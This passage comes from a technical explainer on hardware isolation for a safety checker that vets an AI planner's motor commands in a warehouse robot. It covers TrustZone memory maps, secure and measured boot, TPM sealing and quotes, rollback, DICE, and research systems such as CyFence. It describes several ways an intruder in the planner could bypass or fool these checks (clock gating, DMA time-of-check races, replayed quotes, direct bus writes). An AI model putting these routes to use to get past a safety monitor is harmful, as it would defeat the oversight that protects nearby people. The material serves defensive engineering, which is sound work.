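| Wheel motors | Timer TIM1 and its pins | 0x5… | Secure |
| Laser scanner | Serial port UART4, its pins and one DMA channel | 0x5… | Secure |
| Watchdog, which restarts the chip if the checker stops | IWDG | 0x5… | Secure |

The core starts in the secure state, so the checker's start-up code can set up this division before the planner runs. Four of the eight available SAU regions are enough, one each for the planner's internal memory, the external flash, the non-secure peripherals and the entry points. Anything outside these regions stays secure. The start-up code must also set the firewalls that filter access to the chip's memories and peripherals. Secure boot has to ensure that an intruder hasn't replaced the engineers' start-up code.

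An intruder in the planner can now try to overwrite the braking rate at two addresses. A write to 0x34080000 causes a fault in the core, because the SAU classes that address as secure. The SAU allows a write to 0x24080000, but the core marks that write as non-secure, and the firewall in front of SRAM1 discards it because the memory belongs to the secure world. The planner gets no error message, but the chip can raise an interrupt to alert secure software. The robot's checker could then brake, since a properly working planner would not write there.

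If the intruder programs the NPU to write to the same place, the secure guard marks the request as non-secure and the firewall discards it too. STMicroelectronics' *Resource Isolation Framework (RIF) overview for STM32N6* explains that the NPU's own memory has three entrances, each with a firewall, and that the designer must program all three firewalls identically. All of this memory is non-secure in the robot's map, so an error there would disturb the planner but not the checker.

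The checker has to read the planner's speed command through its 0x2 address. The 0x3 address would not work because this chip's memory firewalls also block secure requests to non-secure memory.

An intruder who cannot write to the motor timer's protected registers might still switch off its clock and freeze the output. The clock controller blocks this for TIM1, UART4 and the watchdog because it automatically follows their security settings. It does not do this for pins and DMA engines, so according to the manual, the designer has to keep their security settings consistent with those of their clocks. The designer also has to set separate security bits for the main clock and the voltage settings, because a planner that could slow down the whole chip would slow down the checker.

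The pins have a similar gap, because a few non-secure functions can connect to secure pins. In the manual's example, a tamper-detection input can pick up the traffic of a secure serial port on the same pin. Clock and alarm functions can also drive some pins as outputs. The robot's designer should make these functions secure wherever they share a pin with the motors or the scanner. The designer will notice the opposite mistake at once, because if a secure peripheral uses a non-secure pin, the chip replaces its signal with zeros.

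After a reset, memories and pins are secure by default, but most peripherals are not. If a designer forgets to assign a block of memory, the planner won't work, but if they forget to secure TIM1, the robot will pass every ordinary test while the AI component has free access to the motors. Once the settings are correct, the start-up code can set lock bits that fix the peripheral assignments until the next reset.

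### What TrustZone does not provide

TrustZone blocks unauthorized requests on the chip's bus but does not encrypt memory, so someone who connects a probe to an external memory chip can read what is stored there. The STM32N6 has a separate engine that encrypts external memory.

TrustZone also does not separate programs within the secure world from each other. If the robot's checker shares that world with a payment service or a video-decryption module, a flaw in one may expose the other. A trusted operating system can keep them apart with page tables or an MPU, but the checker then depends on that operating system as it previously depended on Linux. Newer Cortex-A designs can run a hypervisor inside the secure world. The STM32N6 instead lets secure software label each bus master's requests with a compartment number and restrict regions of memory to certain numbers. STMicroelectronics intended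 this mainly for chips that hold networks from several AI suppliers, who must all trust the same secure operating system.

A device also cannot use TrustZone alone to prove which software it is running. This proof, called attestation, requires a protected key and a trustworthy record of start-up. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) says that attestation lets a distant party rely on the isolation within a machine. Without it, the warehouse operator cannot tell remotely whether a robot has the approved checker or an altered one.

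For a checker, the most serious omission is that TrustZone does not guarantee processor time. STMicroelectronics' *Security with STM32N6* describes the two worlds as two virtual processors that time-share one real processor. A secure timer can give the checker time to run, but designers have to configure the interrupts correctly and allow for delays from shared memory and caches. TrustZone also provides no backup core if the only one fails.

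The standard IEC 60730 covers automatic controls in household appliances, and its Class C applies where a failure could cause something like an explosion, as in a gas burner. Parodi, a marketing engineer at Renesas, says that TrustZone can separate Class C software from other software on one microcontroller, and that the German testing institute VDE confirmed this. The VDE report covers one investigation of one sample. Parodi adds that TrustZone does not itself meet the Class C requirements, because the manufacturer must still test how the system behaves when its hardware develops a fault.

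### Realms and AgenTEE

Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) lets a company run a large program on someone else's device without revealing its contents. TrustZone systems are too restrictive for this because they usually reserve a fixed part of memory for a few programs that the device maker has approved. CCA adds a realm world, where virtual machines called realms can each run a complete operating system in memory that neither the normal operating system nor the hypervisor can read. The device can create realms while running if it has enough memory, and each realm can prove to its owner which software it started with.

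*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) uses realms to isolate the parts of an AI agent on an edge device such as a phone. One realm holds the language model, another holds the program that builds its prompts and selects its tools, and outside applications run in their own realms. The realms exchange messages through shared memory that the hypervisor cannot access. The suppliers of these parts distrust one another and the device's operating system, and each wants to protect its model weights, prompts or access keys. Each supplier verifies the software in its realm before sending its secrets.

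The researchers found no commercial CCA hardware, so they used a prototype of CCA on a Radxa Rock 5B, a small single-board computer. They ran a chatbot and a travel planner, each with two small language models, and report the median of nine queries for each combination. With the larger model, of about a billion parameters, the chatbot took 277.80 seconds per query when the agent and the model ran as ordinary processes and 289.55 seconds when they ran in realms. Across all four combinations, total time rose by 4.08 to 5.14 per cent. Running the chatbot in ordinary virtual machines added more than half of the extra 11.75 seconds, and the realms themselves added less than 5 seconds.

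These figures show that isolation adds little to a computation that is already very slow. The processor ran the whole computation because realms could not yet use a neural accelerator securely. The researchers base their security argument on CCA's design and did not try to break into a realm.

In the robot, the device needs protection from the AI component, but AgenTEE mainly provides the reverse. Its realms would stop an intruder in the operating system from altering the network's weights, which would remove one cause of bad commands. But running the network in a realm would not make it any less dangerous when it misreads a camera image.

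A CCA realm is also a poor place for the checker, because the hypervisor still decides when each realm runs. An intruder who controlled the hypervisor could not read or change the checker, but could deny it processor time. CCA does remove the hypervisor from the TCB for confidentiality, which reduces the trusted software from about 300,000 lines to a 27,000-line program that manages the realms, plus the secure monitor. A CCA chip can keep TrustZone's secure world beside its realms, so a designer could put the AI component in a realm and the checker in the secure world, started by a secure timer.

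## What secure boot and a TPM can prove

TrustZone protects whatever software the start-up code puts into the secure world. If an intruder replaces the warehouse robot's checker in flash storage and restarts the robot, TrustZone guards the replacement as well as it guarded the original. Engineers have two defences against this, both based on hashes, which are short fingerprints that change whenever a file changes. With secure boot, each stage of start-up runs the next stage only if that stage has a valid signature. With measured boot, each stage records a hash of the next one before running it, and a TPM keeps the record. The TPM can then withhold a key from a robot that started the wrong software, or sign a statement of which software the robot started.

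### From read-only code to the planner

Suppose the robot's computer is an NVIDIA Jetson module, which combines Arm cores with a graphics processor for neural networks. The engineers have built the checker into the secure world's software image.

When the power comes on, the chip first runs BootROM, a program fixed in the silicon that serves as the root of trust. BootROM has to recognise releases written after the chip was made, so it relies on a public key. The robot maker signs each release with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* explains that the maker burns a hash of the public key into fuses, bits that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. BootROM hashes the key supplied with the boot image, compares the result with the hash in the fuses, then uses the key to check the signature. If an intruder signs an altered image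 with another key, that key's hash won't match the one in the fuses.

On the Jetson Thor series, the maker can prepare 16 keys. The fuses hold one hash computed from the hashes of all 16. Any of the keys can sign an image, and the maker can revoke 15 of them. If someone steals a signing key, the maker can switch to another without replacing the chip. Mistakes in burning fuses are permanent, and burning them in the wrong order can leave the module unusable.

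The rest of the chain runs in this order:

1. NVIDIA's early boot code prepares the chip.
2. A bootloader called MB2 prepares the secure world.
3. The secure world's image starts. It contains the secure monitor, OP-TEE and this robot's checker.
4. UEFI, a standard type of firmware for loading operating systems, starts Linux.
5. Linux starts the planner and loads the network's weights.

The key hash in the fuses covers the boot chain only as far as UEFI, which checks Linux with a separate set of keys that the maker has to set up. If the maker burns the fuses without setting up those keys, the robot starts only an approved checker but accepts any Linux kernel. The checker can still work because it already treats Linux as hostile, but nobody can rely on the planner being the approved one.

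UEFI does not check the weights file, so Linux has to. It can use dm-verity, which checks each block read from a read-only partition against a stored tree of hashes. Texas Instruments' *Linux SDK for AM62L* lists dm-verity as part of the chain of trust for that embedded chip.

The boot chain can start on processors other than the cores that run Linux. In NVIDIA's vehicle computers, according to the company's *DRIVE AGX Boot Flow*, a boot processor and a security processor prepare the hardware while the main processor is still off.

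### Refusing and recording

Secure boot checks inside the robot whether software may run, but it gives the fleet operator no evidence of the result. The operator could query Linux to learn which checker is present, but an intruder who controls Linux could falsify the reply. Secure boot also accepts everything the maker ever signed, including old releases with known flaws.

Measured boot records what loads but does not block it, so an altered checker would still run, and the record would contain a hash that nobody had approved. NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM* describes a start-up in which the boot components both verify and measure what comes next, so the maker can have the device refuse altered code and also keep a record.

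If Linux kept the record of software hashes in a file, an altered program could replace its own hash with the expected one. A TPM prevents this by storing the record in platform configuration registers (PCRs), which software can add to but not overwrite.

### The extend rule

Most PCRs contain zeros after a restart. To add a measurement, software asks the TPM to extend a register:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

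Here || means the TPM joins the two values end to end, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Arthur and Challener, in *Platform Configuration Registers*, point out that nobody can remove a measurement, because the hash is one-way.

A toy version with two-digit numbers shows the effect. Its hash function joins the old register value and the measurement into a four-digit number, squares it, and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The measurements are 12 for the bootloader, 25 for the approved checker and 31 for Linux. An intruder has altered the checker on the second robot, which changes the checker's measurement to 26.

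| Stage | Approved robot | Altered robot |
|---|---|---|
| After a restart | 00 | 00 |
| Bootloader (12) | 0012 gives 47 | 0012 gives 47 |
| Checker (25 or 26) | 4725 gives 08 | 4726 gives 50 |
| Linux (31) | 0831 gives 18 | 5031 gives 72 |

The bootloader measures the checker before the checker runs, so the altered code cannot stop the bootloader from entering 26. Once running, the altered code can extend the register repeatedly, but each new value is computed from the previous one, starting with 50. A restart resets the register to zero, but the bootloader then measures the checker again.

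The intruder's only remaining option is to find a false measurement for Linux that brings the register back to 18. In the toy example, the intruder can easily try all hundred possible measurements and find that 02 works, because 5002 also gives 18. With SHA-256 there are about 10⁷⁷ possible measurements, and nobody knows a practical shortcut.

The final PCR value shows whether the whole sequence was right, but not which measurement was wrong. The boot software therefore keeps an event log of the individual measurements in ordinary memory. A server can repeat the calculation from the log and compare the result with the PCR. If an intruder edits the log, the result will no longer match the PCR.

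Designers also spread the measurements over several registers. On its network switches, for example, NVIDIA uses PCR 0 for the platform firmware, PCR 4 for the bootloaders and the kernel, and PCR 7 for the secure boot policy. *Trusted Platform Module*, a page from the Arch Linux wiki, notes that the operating system can reset PCR 23, which is meant for applications, although Intel's list of ways to change a PCR includes only commands that add measurements. If an engineer put the planner's measurement in PCR 23, an intruder in Linux could erase it.

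### Sealing the motor key

The robot itself can use the record to control access to a key. *fTPM* (Raj, Saroiu and colleagues, 2016) describes the two commands involved. Seal attaches a policy, such as a list of PCR values, to a piece of data and encrypts the data with a key that belongs to the TPM. Unseal decrypts the data only if the current PCR values match the policy. Windows uses this for disk encryption, so a thief who moves the disk to another computer cannot read it.

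In the warehouse robot, the sealed data is a key used to authenticate motor commands. The motor controller is a separate circuit with its own copy of the key, and it rejects any command without a code computed from that key. The engineers seal the checker's copy to the PCR values of the approved start-up, and the checker uses the TPM to unseal it at power-on. If an intruder has altered the checker, the PCR values differ, so that copy stays encrypted and the brakes stay on.

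The PCR policy does not depend on who requests the motor key. The values are still correct after a normal start, so an intruder who later takes over Linux could request the key too. The checker starts before Linux and can prevent this by extending one of the listed registers with an arbitrary number as soon as it has the key. The values then stop matching until the next restart. From then on, the key exists only in the checker's memory, where TrustZone protects it, and the TPM has no further part in controlling the wheels.

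This works for a machine that is safe when it stands still. A drone should unseal its key before take-off, because a TPM that does not release the key after a restart in the air would itself be a danger.

### A quote for the fleet operator

Before giving a robot work, the fleet operator wants to know whether it started the approved software. The operator's server sends the robot a nonce, which is a random number the server has never used before. The robot's TPM signs the nonce together with a digest of the selected PCR values, using a key that never leaves the TPM in usable form. This signed report is called a quote. The server checks the signature, the nonce and the PCR values, and gives the robot no jobs if any is wrong.

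Without the nonce, an intruder could record a good quote, alter the checker and then send the recorded quote again. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that defines the TPM, calls the field that carries the nonce "qualifying data" in its *Trusted Platform Module Library* specification (2019).

The server must also check which device signed the quote. Otherwise, an altered robot could forward the server's request to a healthy robot and return that robot's quote as its own. Each TPM has an endorsement key, which serves as its permanent identity, and a certificate that authenticates the key. In NVIDIA's scheme, the certificate contains the device's serial number by default.

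To check the PCR values, the operator needs a list of correct ones. The tool in NVIDIA's *Device-Side Operations* calculates the expected value of PCR 0, which covers Jetson's own boot chain, from the software images. For the registers that UEFI fills, NVIDIA's procedure reads the event log on a device. The operator must use a robot known to be clean for this, because if the list came from a compromised robot, others with the same compromise would pass the check. An attestation program such as Keylime can then compare the whole fleet's PCR values with the list.

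Refusing to give a robot jobs does not stop it if it is already moving, and an intruder who controls its Linux system does not need the operator's jobs. Unlike the quote, the sealed motor key keeps an altered checker from moving the wheels even when the robot has no network connection.

### Old releases with valid signatures

Suppose version 6 of the checker has a flaw and version 7 fixes it. If an intruder reinstalls version 6, it passes secure boot because the maker's signature on it is still valid. Raj and colleagues call this a rollback attack, and they report that Google's Chrome OS devices use the TPM to prevent it.

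A monotonic counter, a number in the TPM's permanent memory that can go up but not down, guards against rollback to an older release. Each release has a version number, and the boot code does not run any release whose number is below the counter. The boot code should raise the counter to 7, which blocks version 6, only after version 7 has started properly. Otherwise, if version 7 turned out to be faulty, the robot would have no version left to run.

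Sealed keys need the same protection. When the engineers released version 7, they sealed a new copy of the motor key to the new PCR values, but an intruder may have kept the old sealed copy and the old software. If the intruder restored both, the PCR values would match the old policy and the TPM would release the key. The policy for version 6 should also require that the counter still reads 6.

### Updating the checker and the model

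Under a strict policy, a legitimate update blocks access to the motor key just as an attack would, because any new release changes the PCR values. The straightforward remedy is to calculate the new values and seal the key to them before the restart. The approved software has to do this while it still holds the key, and if it makes a mistake, the robot can't use its motors after restarting.

The wiki page describes a more flexible method, in which the secret depends on a signed policy. The policy specifies a public key instead of fixed PCR values. The engineers sign each new set of approved values, and the TPM releases the motor key if the current values carry a valid signature. Nobody has to reseal the motor key when the approved values change. However, whoever holds the signing key can approve any software, so the signing key is part of the TCB.

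The robot's engineers may replace the neural network every week but the checker only once a year, so it makes sense to record their hashes in different registers. Linux hashes the weights file and extends the result into a register that no software can reset. The motor key's policy doesn't depend on that register, so changing the model doesn't affect access to the key. The quote includes the register, so the operator can see which model each robot has loaded. During a rollout, the operator accepts the values for both the old and new models, then stops accepting the old value once every robot has switched.

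An intruder who controls Linux before it hashes the model file can record the approved hash and load a different model. The model's entry is therefore trustworthy only if Linux was uncompromised when it made the entry. The checker's entry doesn't depend on Linux because the boot code makes it.

### What happens after start-up

A TPM responds to requests, but it does not monitor the processor and cannot stop a program. Suppose the robot starts at eight o'clock with approved software. At nine, an intruder sends a malformed camera image, exploits a flaw in the image library and takes over the planner's process. At ten, the operator requests a quote from the TPM. The signature is valid and the PCR values are correct, because the robot did start the approved software. The new nonce proves that the quote is fresh, but the measurements in it date from startup, two hours earlier.

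The secure world can take new measurements while the robot runs by periodically hashing the Linux kernel's code, which should seldom change. This detects an intruder who modifies the code, but not one who changes only data, such as the planner's route or a list of which functions to call, because data changes all the time in normal use. A restart removes an intruder who exists only in memory, but the flaw that let them in can be exploited again.

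While running, the robot depends on TrustZone or a hypervisor to contain an intruder. The TPM provides evidence that the right isolation software and checker were in place when the robot booted.

The hash of a model's weights identifies the model but cannot prove that it works correctly. A network that mistakes a shiny floor for open space passes every check in the laboratory and in the warehouse, because its hash is the same in both places. Once engineers discover the fault, the operator can use the hash to find every robot that still runs the faulty version. Attestation has the same limit for the checker and any other guardrail. If the engineers sign a release with the wrong braking rate, secure boot accepts it, the TPM unseals the motor key, and the quote matches the list.

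### A TPM chip or a TPM program

The original form of the TPM is a discrete chip on the circuit board, with its own small processor, memory and random-number generator. Many boards don't have one, but a TPM can also run as a program in a trusted execution environment. *Hardware vs Firmware TPM*, an article by the vendor wolfSSL, says this lets a maker add a TPM to hardware it has already sold, but provides less physical security. A discrete TPM comes in a tamper-resistant package, though anyone who opens the robot can reach the bus that connects it to the processor.

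Raj and colleagues at Microsoft built a firmware TPM in TrustZone's secure world, and millions of Windows phones and tablets used it. The team found that TrustZone isolated the running program well enough but lacked several other things a TPM needs.

The most serious omission was storage, because TrustZone has no permanent memory of its own. The secure world can encrypt its data and store it in ordinary flash, but encryption doesn't stop an intruder from restoring an older encrypted copy, including its old counter. The team therefore required a flash chip with a replay-protected memory block (RPMB). The secure world and the flash controller share a key. Each write carries a code computed from that key and the current value of a write counter, so an old write message no longer works. Each read carries a nonce, so Linux, which passes the messages along, cannot replay an old response. The team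 also required fuses that only the secure world could read. These held a different secret in each device, and the encryption keys were derived from that secret.

Power can fail halfway through a change that needs several writes. The firmware TPM therefore keeps two copies of every block and a row of bits showing which copy is valid. It writes the new data to the spare copies, then marks them all valid by replacing the row of bits in one write.

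Many chips also lacked a source of random numbers dedicated to the secure world, so the team made one a hardware requirement too. A slow source delays start-up. For example, one that supplies 20 random bits a second takes 25 seconds to collect 500.

TrustZone also has no secure clock, which a TPM needs to enforce, for example, a waiting period after too many wrong passwords. The firmware TPM can count time while the device is on, but it needs Linux to save the count, and a hostile Linux could block the save and then restart the device to turn the clock back. The team's solution, which it calls fate sharing, is for the firmware TPM to handle the clock before every command and provide no service if it cannot save the time when it needs to.

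Similarly, the TPM cannot record wrong password attempts during start-up after the firmware has shut down its storage drivers and before the operating system has loaded its own. The team had the TPM set a warning mark in storage beforehand and clear it when storage returned. If the device restarts in between, the TPM finds the mark, treats the restart as an attack and locks itself, typically for several minutes. A loose battery could therefore keep a robot from moving during that time, even though nobody has attacked it.

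Creating an RSA key could take more than ten seconds on early tablets, and the small operating system in the secure world could not interrupt a running program. As another compromise, the firmware TPM pauses during long commands, saves its progress and returns the processor to the main operating system, which can resume the command. Without these pauses, or a secure timer that can interrupt the TPM, a safety checker in the same secure world could not run until the command finished. During a ten-second wait, the warehouse robot would miss 500 checks and could travel 20 metres.

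The team compared four mobile devices with firmware TPMs to three machines with discrete TPMs, running each command ten times. On average, the slowest firmware TPM was 2.4 times as fast as the fastest discrete TPM at decryption and about 15 times as fast at sealing. The robot gains little from this speed because it uses the TPM only at start-up and for quotes, outside the 20-millisecond control cycle.

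Neither form can guarantee availability. Raj and colleagues concede that a hostile operating system could erase the storage or never call the firmware TPM, and such attacks are outside the scope of the TPM 2.0 specification. In the robot, these attacks would result in a missing key or a missing quote, and either would leave the robot standing still or without work.

### What Jetson offers in 2026

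NVIDIA introduced a firmware TPM for its Jetson modules in version 6.1 of their JetPack software, and now offers version 7.2.2. The TPM runs as a trusted application on OP-TEE. The current edition of NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM* covers the AGX Thor, AGX Orin, Orin NX and Orin Nano series.

A firmware TPM cannot prove a device's identity until it has a certificate from the robot maker or a contractor, whereas a discrete TPM arrives with one from its manufacturer. Providing that certificate requires a separate secret in each module's fuses and a certificate authority that the operator accepts. Using a discrete TPM on Jetson presents a different problem. In *TPM support PCR in L4T UEFI Nvidia EDK2*, sidalit asked on NVIDIA's forum about using one with JetPack 6.1 and was told that Jetson's UEFI did not support it. Without a custom driver, the chip could store keys, but its PCRs would lack UEFI's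 measurements.

Between Jetson Linux 36.4.4 and 38.4, NVIDIA changed how the firmware TPM generates its RSA endorsement key. A maker who upgrades must keep the old TPM software, move to a different type of key, or issue new certificates, or the operator's server may reject healthy robots. The same upgrade moves OP-TEE's default storage folder, which is in the Linux file system. Anyone who plans to rely on a counter stored there should check whether replay-protected memory backs the folder, for the reason Raj and colleagues gave.

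The current specification is Version 185 of March 2026, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library*. It adds two algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, one for exchanging keys and one for signatures, including those on quotes. NVIDIA bases its firmware TPM on the previous version, which it calls 1.84. The group also publishes reference code that NVIDIA and others use to build their products. Its *Errata for TCG Trusted Platform Module Library v184* (2026) lists corrections to that code, some as recent as August. A robot maker has to deliver such corrections as firmware updates.

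A firmware TPM also has a circular weakness. On Jetson, the TPM is part of the secure world's image and also holds the measurement of that image. An intruder who managed to start a malicious image could therefore make it report any PCR values. Secure boot is supposed to prevent this, so the quote depends on secure boot as well as on the TPM. The TPM's keys don't help, because the derivation that NVIDIA documents for Orin computes the TPM's secret from a fuse, the serial number and a random number, without using the hash of the running software. An old image with a valid signature and a known flaw would receive the same secret as the current one.

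SecurityInfoWatch's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* describes a partial remedy. Newer versions of the TPM standard add keys tied to the TPM's own firmware, so a server can check whether the TPM is running the firmware version it should.

### DICE for small devices

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), another Trusted Computing Group design, makes all of a device's secrets depend on its software. It needs only a few fuses and a short program in read-only memory, not a TPM, and it suits microcontrollers like the one in the smaller robot.

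Each chip has a random secret that only the read-only code can use. At start-up, this code hashes the first piece of replaceable software and combines the hash with the secret:

secret_1 = KDF(chip secret, H(first software))

KDF stands for key derivation function, a one-way calculation that produces keys. The read-only code passes secret_1 to the first software and then locks the chip secret until the next restart. The first software derives a secret for the next stage from secret_1 and a hash of that stage, and erases secret_1 before handing over control. If an intruder alters the checker, it receives a different secret. It cannot calculate the approved checker's secret because the chip secret is locked and secret_1 has been erased.

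This has much the same effect as sealing. If the engineers encrypt the motor key with a key derived from the approved checker's secret, only that checker can decrypt it. The method also provides a form of attestation. The first software creates a signing key for the next stage and issues a certificate that contains that stage's hash. The next stage then signs the operator's nonce.

DICE has no registers to extend later. It also has no counter, so rollback protection must come from elsewhere on the chip. Every update changes the secrets, so the maker must arrange to move the motor key from the old checker to the new one. An intruder who exploits a flaw in the approved checker and steals its secret can keep impersonating it, even from another machine, until the maker replaces that release and the operator stops accepting its certificate.

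## Checking the AI's commands before they reach the motors

Even if the approved safety checker starts correctly and stays intact, it may not control the wheels. If Linux can also write to the motor driver, a compromised planner can bypass the checker by sending commands directly to the driver.

*Integrating Security into Legacy Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hasan, 2020) demonstrates an attack on a robotic arm. The arm's computer runs Linux and controls the grip through I2C, a two-wire bus common on embedded boards. To move the grip, a program writes four bytes to the motor's registers. The bytes 0, 0, 65, 2 open the grip, and 0, 0, 164, 1 close it. A program with privileged access to the bus can write any values, and nothing checks whether they make sense. Hasan sent false values that kept the arm from picking up or dropping objects.

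### Closing the other routes

Security engineers call the missing property complete mediation, which means every command passes through the checker. Hasan's remedy, Contego-TEE, adds code to the Linux kernel's I2C driver. This code sends each command to a verifier in the secure world and waits for permission. It kept false commands from switching off a wheel motor on a line-following rover.

The rover's computer was a Raspberry Pi 3, which has TrustZone's processor states but lacks the hardware to protect memory or peripherals, according to OP-TEE's *Raspberry Pi 3*. An intruder who controlled the kernel could therefore skip the modified driver and write to the I2C controller directly. Hasan sent his false commands through the driver, so his experiment tested the verifier's rules but not whether an intruder could bypass the verifier.

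On a chip with the full hardware, the designer can assign the motor interface to the secure world, as in the map for the smaller warehouse robot. The designer must also check for other routes to the motor. If the camera and the motor driver share an I2C bus, giving Linux access to the bus for the camera also gives it access to the motor driver. The motor driver may also have a separate port for configuration or firmware updates. TrustZone cannot control anything beyond the chip's pins, so a motor driver on a network with other computers needs a further defence, such as the sealed motor key described earlier.

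The checker's sensors must also be assigned to the secure world, because an intruder who supplied the distance to the nearest person could report an empty hall. The map already assigns the laser scanner there, and the wheel encoder, which measures the robot's current speed, should be too.

### One command from planner to wheel

On the smaller robot, with its single processor core, a command could take this path:

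1. The planner writes a speed of 2 metres per second and a sequence number to a mailbox, a fixed place in non-secure memory.
2. A secure timer interrupts the planner and starts the checker, which reads the scanner and the wheel encoder.
3. The checker copies the command into secure memory and uses only the copy from then on.
4. It tests whether the speed is within the motor's range and whether the sequence number is new. An old number means that the planner has sent nothing since the last check.
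5. It applies the stopping-distance rule.
6. It converts the approved speed into a setting for the motor timer and writes it to the timer's secure registers.
7. It resets the watchdog and returns the core to the planner.

Copying the command in step 3 prevents anything from changing it after the check. Suppose the mailbox holds 0.5 metres per second when the checker tests it. The planner isn't running at that moment, but the neural accelerator and the non-secure DMA engines may be. An intruder could have programmed one of them to write 2 into the mailbox a few microseconds later. If the checker read the mailbox again in step 6, it would send the motor a speed it had never tested. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. On a chip with several cores, Linux could make the same change from another core.

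The checker must also read each value only once while copying. A C compiler may read a memory location twice even if the source code reads it once, so programmers mark the mailbox as volatile to prevent this. The copy must be in memory that Linux cannot write. Trusted Firmware-A's *Raspberry Pi 3* page warns that both worlds can reach all the memory its software uses on that board, so an intruder in Linux could change the copy as easily as the original.

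For step 5, the rule given at the start allowed only for the 20 milliseconds until the next check. A real robot also keeps moving while the scanner finishes its sweep and the brakes begin to grip. If all these delays together come to *t* = 0.1 seconds, the rule becomes

*vt* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ *d*

The highest speed that satisfies it is

*v*_max = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*

With *a* = 2 metres per second squared and a person *d* = 1.5 metres away, the speed limit is √6.04 − 0.2, or about 2.26 metres per second. The robot's top speed is 2 metres per second, so the planner's command passes. The robot needs 1.2 metres to stop from full speed, so the checker rejects the same command once the person is closer than 1.2 metres. At half a metre, the limit is 1.23 metres per second. The earlier rule would have allowed 1.37, which is too fast if the delay is 0.1 seconds.

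Some commands are dangerous only in combination. In another of Hasan's attacks, the planner's side sent many requests to increase the rover's speed, each acceptable alone. His verifier accepted one per 200-millisecond period and ignored the rest. *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (Hasan and Mohan, 2023) describes a syringe pump that should push three times per dose, and a check that counts the pushes and blocks the fourth. Such counters belong in secure memory, where an intruder cannot reset them. The paper's system, SCATE, checks only a random selection of commands to save time, so it does not provide complete mediation, and an intruder can still forge the commands it skips.

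### CyFence and the anti-lock brake

The warehouse checker can judge a command in advance because stopping distance is easy to predict. For many controllers, engineers cannot say which single command is harmful, but they know how the machine should behave when the controller works properly. Longari, Pozone and colleagues (2025), in *CyFence*, use this knowledge to protect controllers that bring a measured quantity to a target value, called the setpoint. Their design, from the Politecnico di Milano, has three components in the secure world:

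- The *controller data abstraction layer* receives the sensor readings before the controller does. It also stores the parameters that engineers chose at design time.
- The *output validator* tests whether the controller delivered its output on time and whether the machine is behaving as expected.
- The *recovery policy* decides what happens if either test fails.

The controller stays in the normal world. Longari and colleagues argue that moving it into the secure world would add to the code that engineers have to verify, and that verification would be especially hard if the controller used machine learning. Controllers also need updates, and an update mechanism that can rewrite secure memory gives an intruder another way in. Keeping the controller outside also makes the protection depend less on how a particular controller works.

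The test of expected behaviour relies on a result from control theory. If a control loop is linear and stable, its output approaches the setpoint inside a narrowing corridor whose shape engineers can calculate beforehand:

bounds(*t*) = setpoint ± e^(−*ω*ₙ*ξt*)

Here *t* is the time since the manoeuvre began, *ω*ₙ describes how quickly the loop responds, and *ξ* describes how quickly its oscillations die away. The corridor narrows faster when the product *ξω*ₙ is larger. The validator treats any output outside the corridor as a sign of tampering.

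Longari and colleagues tested the idea on an anti-lock brake, which controls how much a wheel skids while the car slows down. Wheel slip is 0 when the wheel rolls freely and 1 when it locks. In their model, the tyre grips best at a slip of about 0.12, so that is the setpoint. At the start of braking, the formula allows values up to 1.12, so even a locked wheel is within the bounds. The validator can detect an attack only after the bounds have narrowed.

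The braking tests were simulations in MATLAB and Simulink, with a model of one wheel carrying a quarter of the car's mass. Each run began at 35 metres per second and ended at 5 metres per second, where an anti-lock brake switches off, so the stopping distances leave out the last stretch before standstill. In these runs, the attacker replaced the setpoint, and the recovery policy switched to an unmodified second controller as soon as the validator detected the attack.

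| Setpoint used by the controller | Detection time | Distance without CyFence | Distance with CyFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (no attack) | – | 62.87 m | 62.87 m |
| 0.1 | 0.88 s | 63.63 m | 63.56 m |
| 0.5 | 0.29 s | 71.87 m | 64.20 m |
| 0.9 | 0.18 s | 90.68 m | 63.87 m |

Without the check, the strongest attack almost locked the wheel and added nearly 28 metres to the stopping distance. With the check, it added less than 1 metre. The medium-strength attack then added slightly more distance than the strongest because the validator took longer to detect it. The weakest attack moved the slip only 0.02 from its proper value, so the slip stayed inside the corridor until the corridor became very narrow, but by then the attack had done little harm.

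The team also tampered with the controller's output and with its gains, the numbers that set how strongly it reacts to an error. Detection took 0.18 to 0.88 seconds across all the reported attacks. The changes to the gains were large, and even the smallest was almost sixfold. Smaller changes may never leave the corridor. Longari and colleagues consider this harmless because a deviation within the bounds still approaches the setpoint. Their argument depends on the model, and they concede that their simplified bounds ignore uncertainty about how the real vehicle behaves. Tyre grip, for example, is a model input that changes with the road.

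CyFence also acts later than the warehouse checker. Its bounds apply to wheel slip, which changes only after the brake has received the bad command. A car at 35 metres per second travels about 6 metres in 0.18 seconds. The delay had little effect in the simulation because the car was still braking, but a robot arm next to a person could cause an injury in the same interval.

On real hardware, the team measured only computing time, using a Nucleo-L552ZE-Q development board, which has a Cortex-M33 microcontroller with TrustZone. The check and the world switches added 27 microseconds to each control cycle when the program looked up the exponential in a table, and 502 microseconds when it calculated it. An anti-lock brake typically has 5 milliseconds per cycle. The experiments therefore suggest that the check is fast enough and, if the model is right, that it would limit the damage. They did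 not include a real brake or an attempt to bypass TrustZone.

The design also assumes that sensor readings arriving over a network are genuine. In a car, they may come over the Controller Area Network (CAN), which connects many of the vehicle's computers. An intruder who forged wheel speeds there could make a locked wheel appear to roll normally, and the secure world would use the false value in its checks.

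### Moving the whole controller into the secure world

Gunnarsson, Vreman and Maggio (2023), in *Trusted Execution of Periodic Tasks for Embedded Systems*, instead put the entire controller in the secure world. Only secure software can reach the controller's timer or the serial port that carries the measurements and motor commands. Every 10 milliseconds the timer interrupts whatever is running, and the controller reads the measurements, calculates a command and sends it. Programs in the normal world can only send requests to change the controller's configuration, and the design requires each request to carry a signature and a rising sequence number.

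The team tested this at Lund University with a controller that tilts a motor-driven beam to keep a rolling ball on its path. Their board, an nRF5340 DK, has a Cortex-M33 core with TrustZone. The attacker controls everything in the normal world and tries to take the processor away from the controller at the worst moment, just after the controller requests a measurement.

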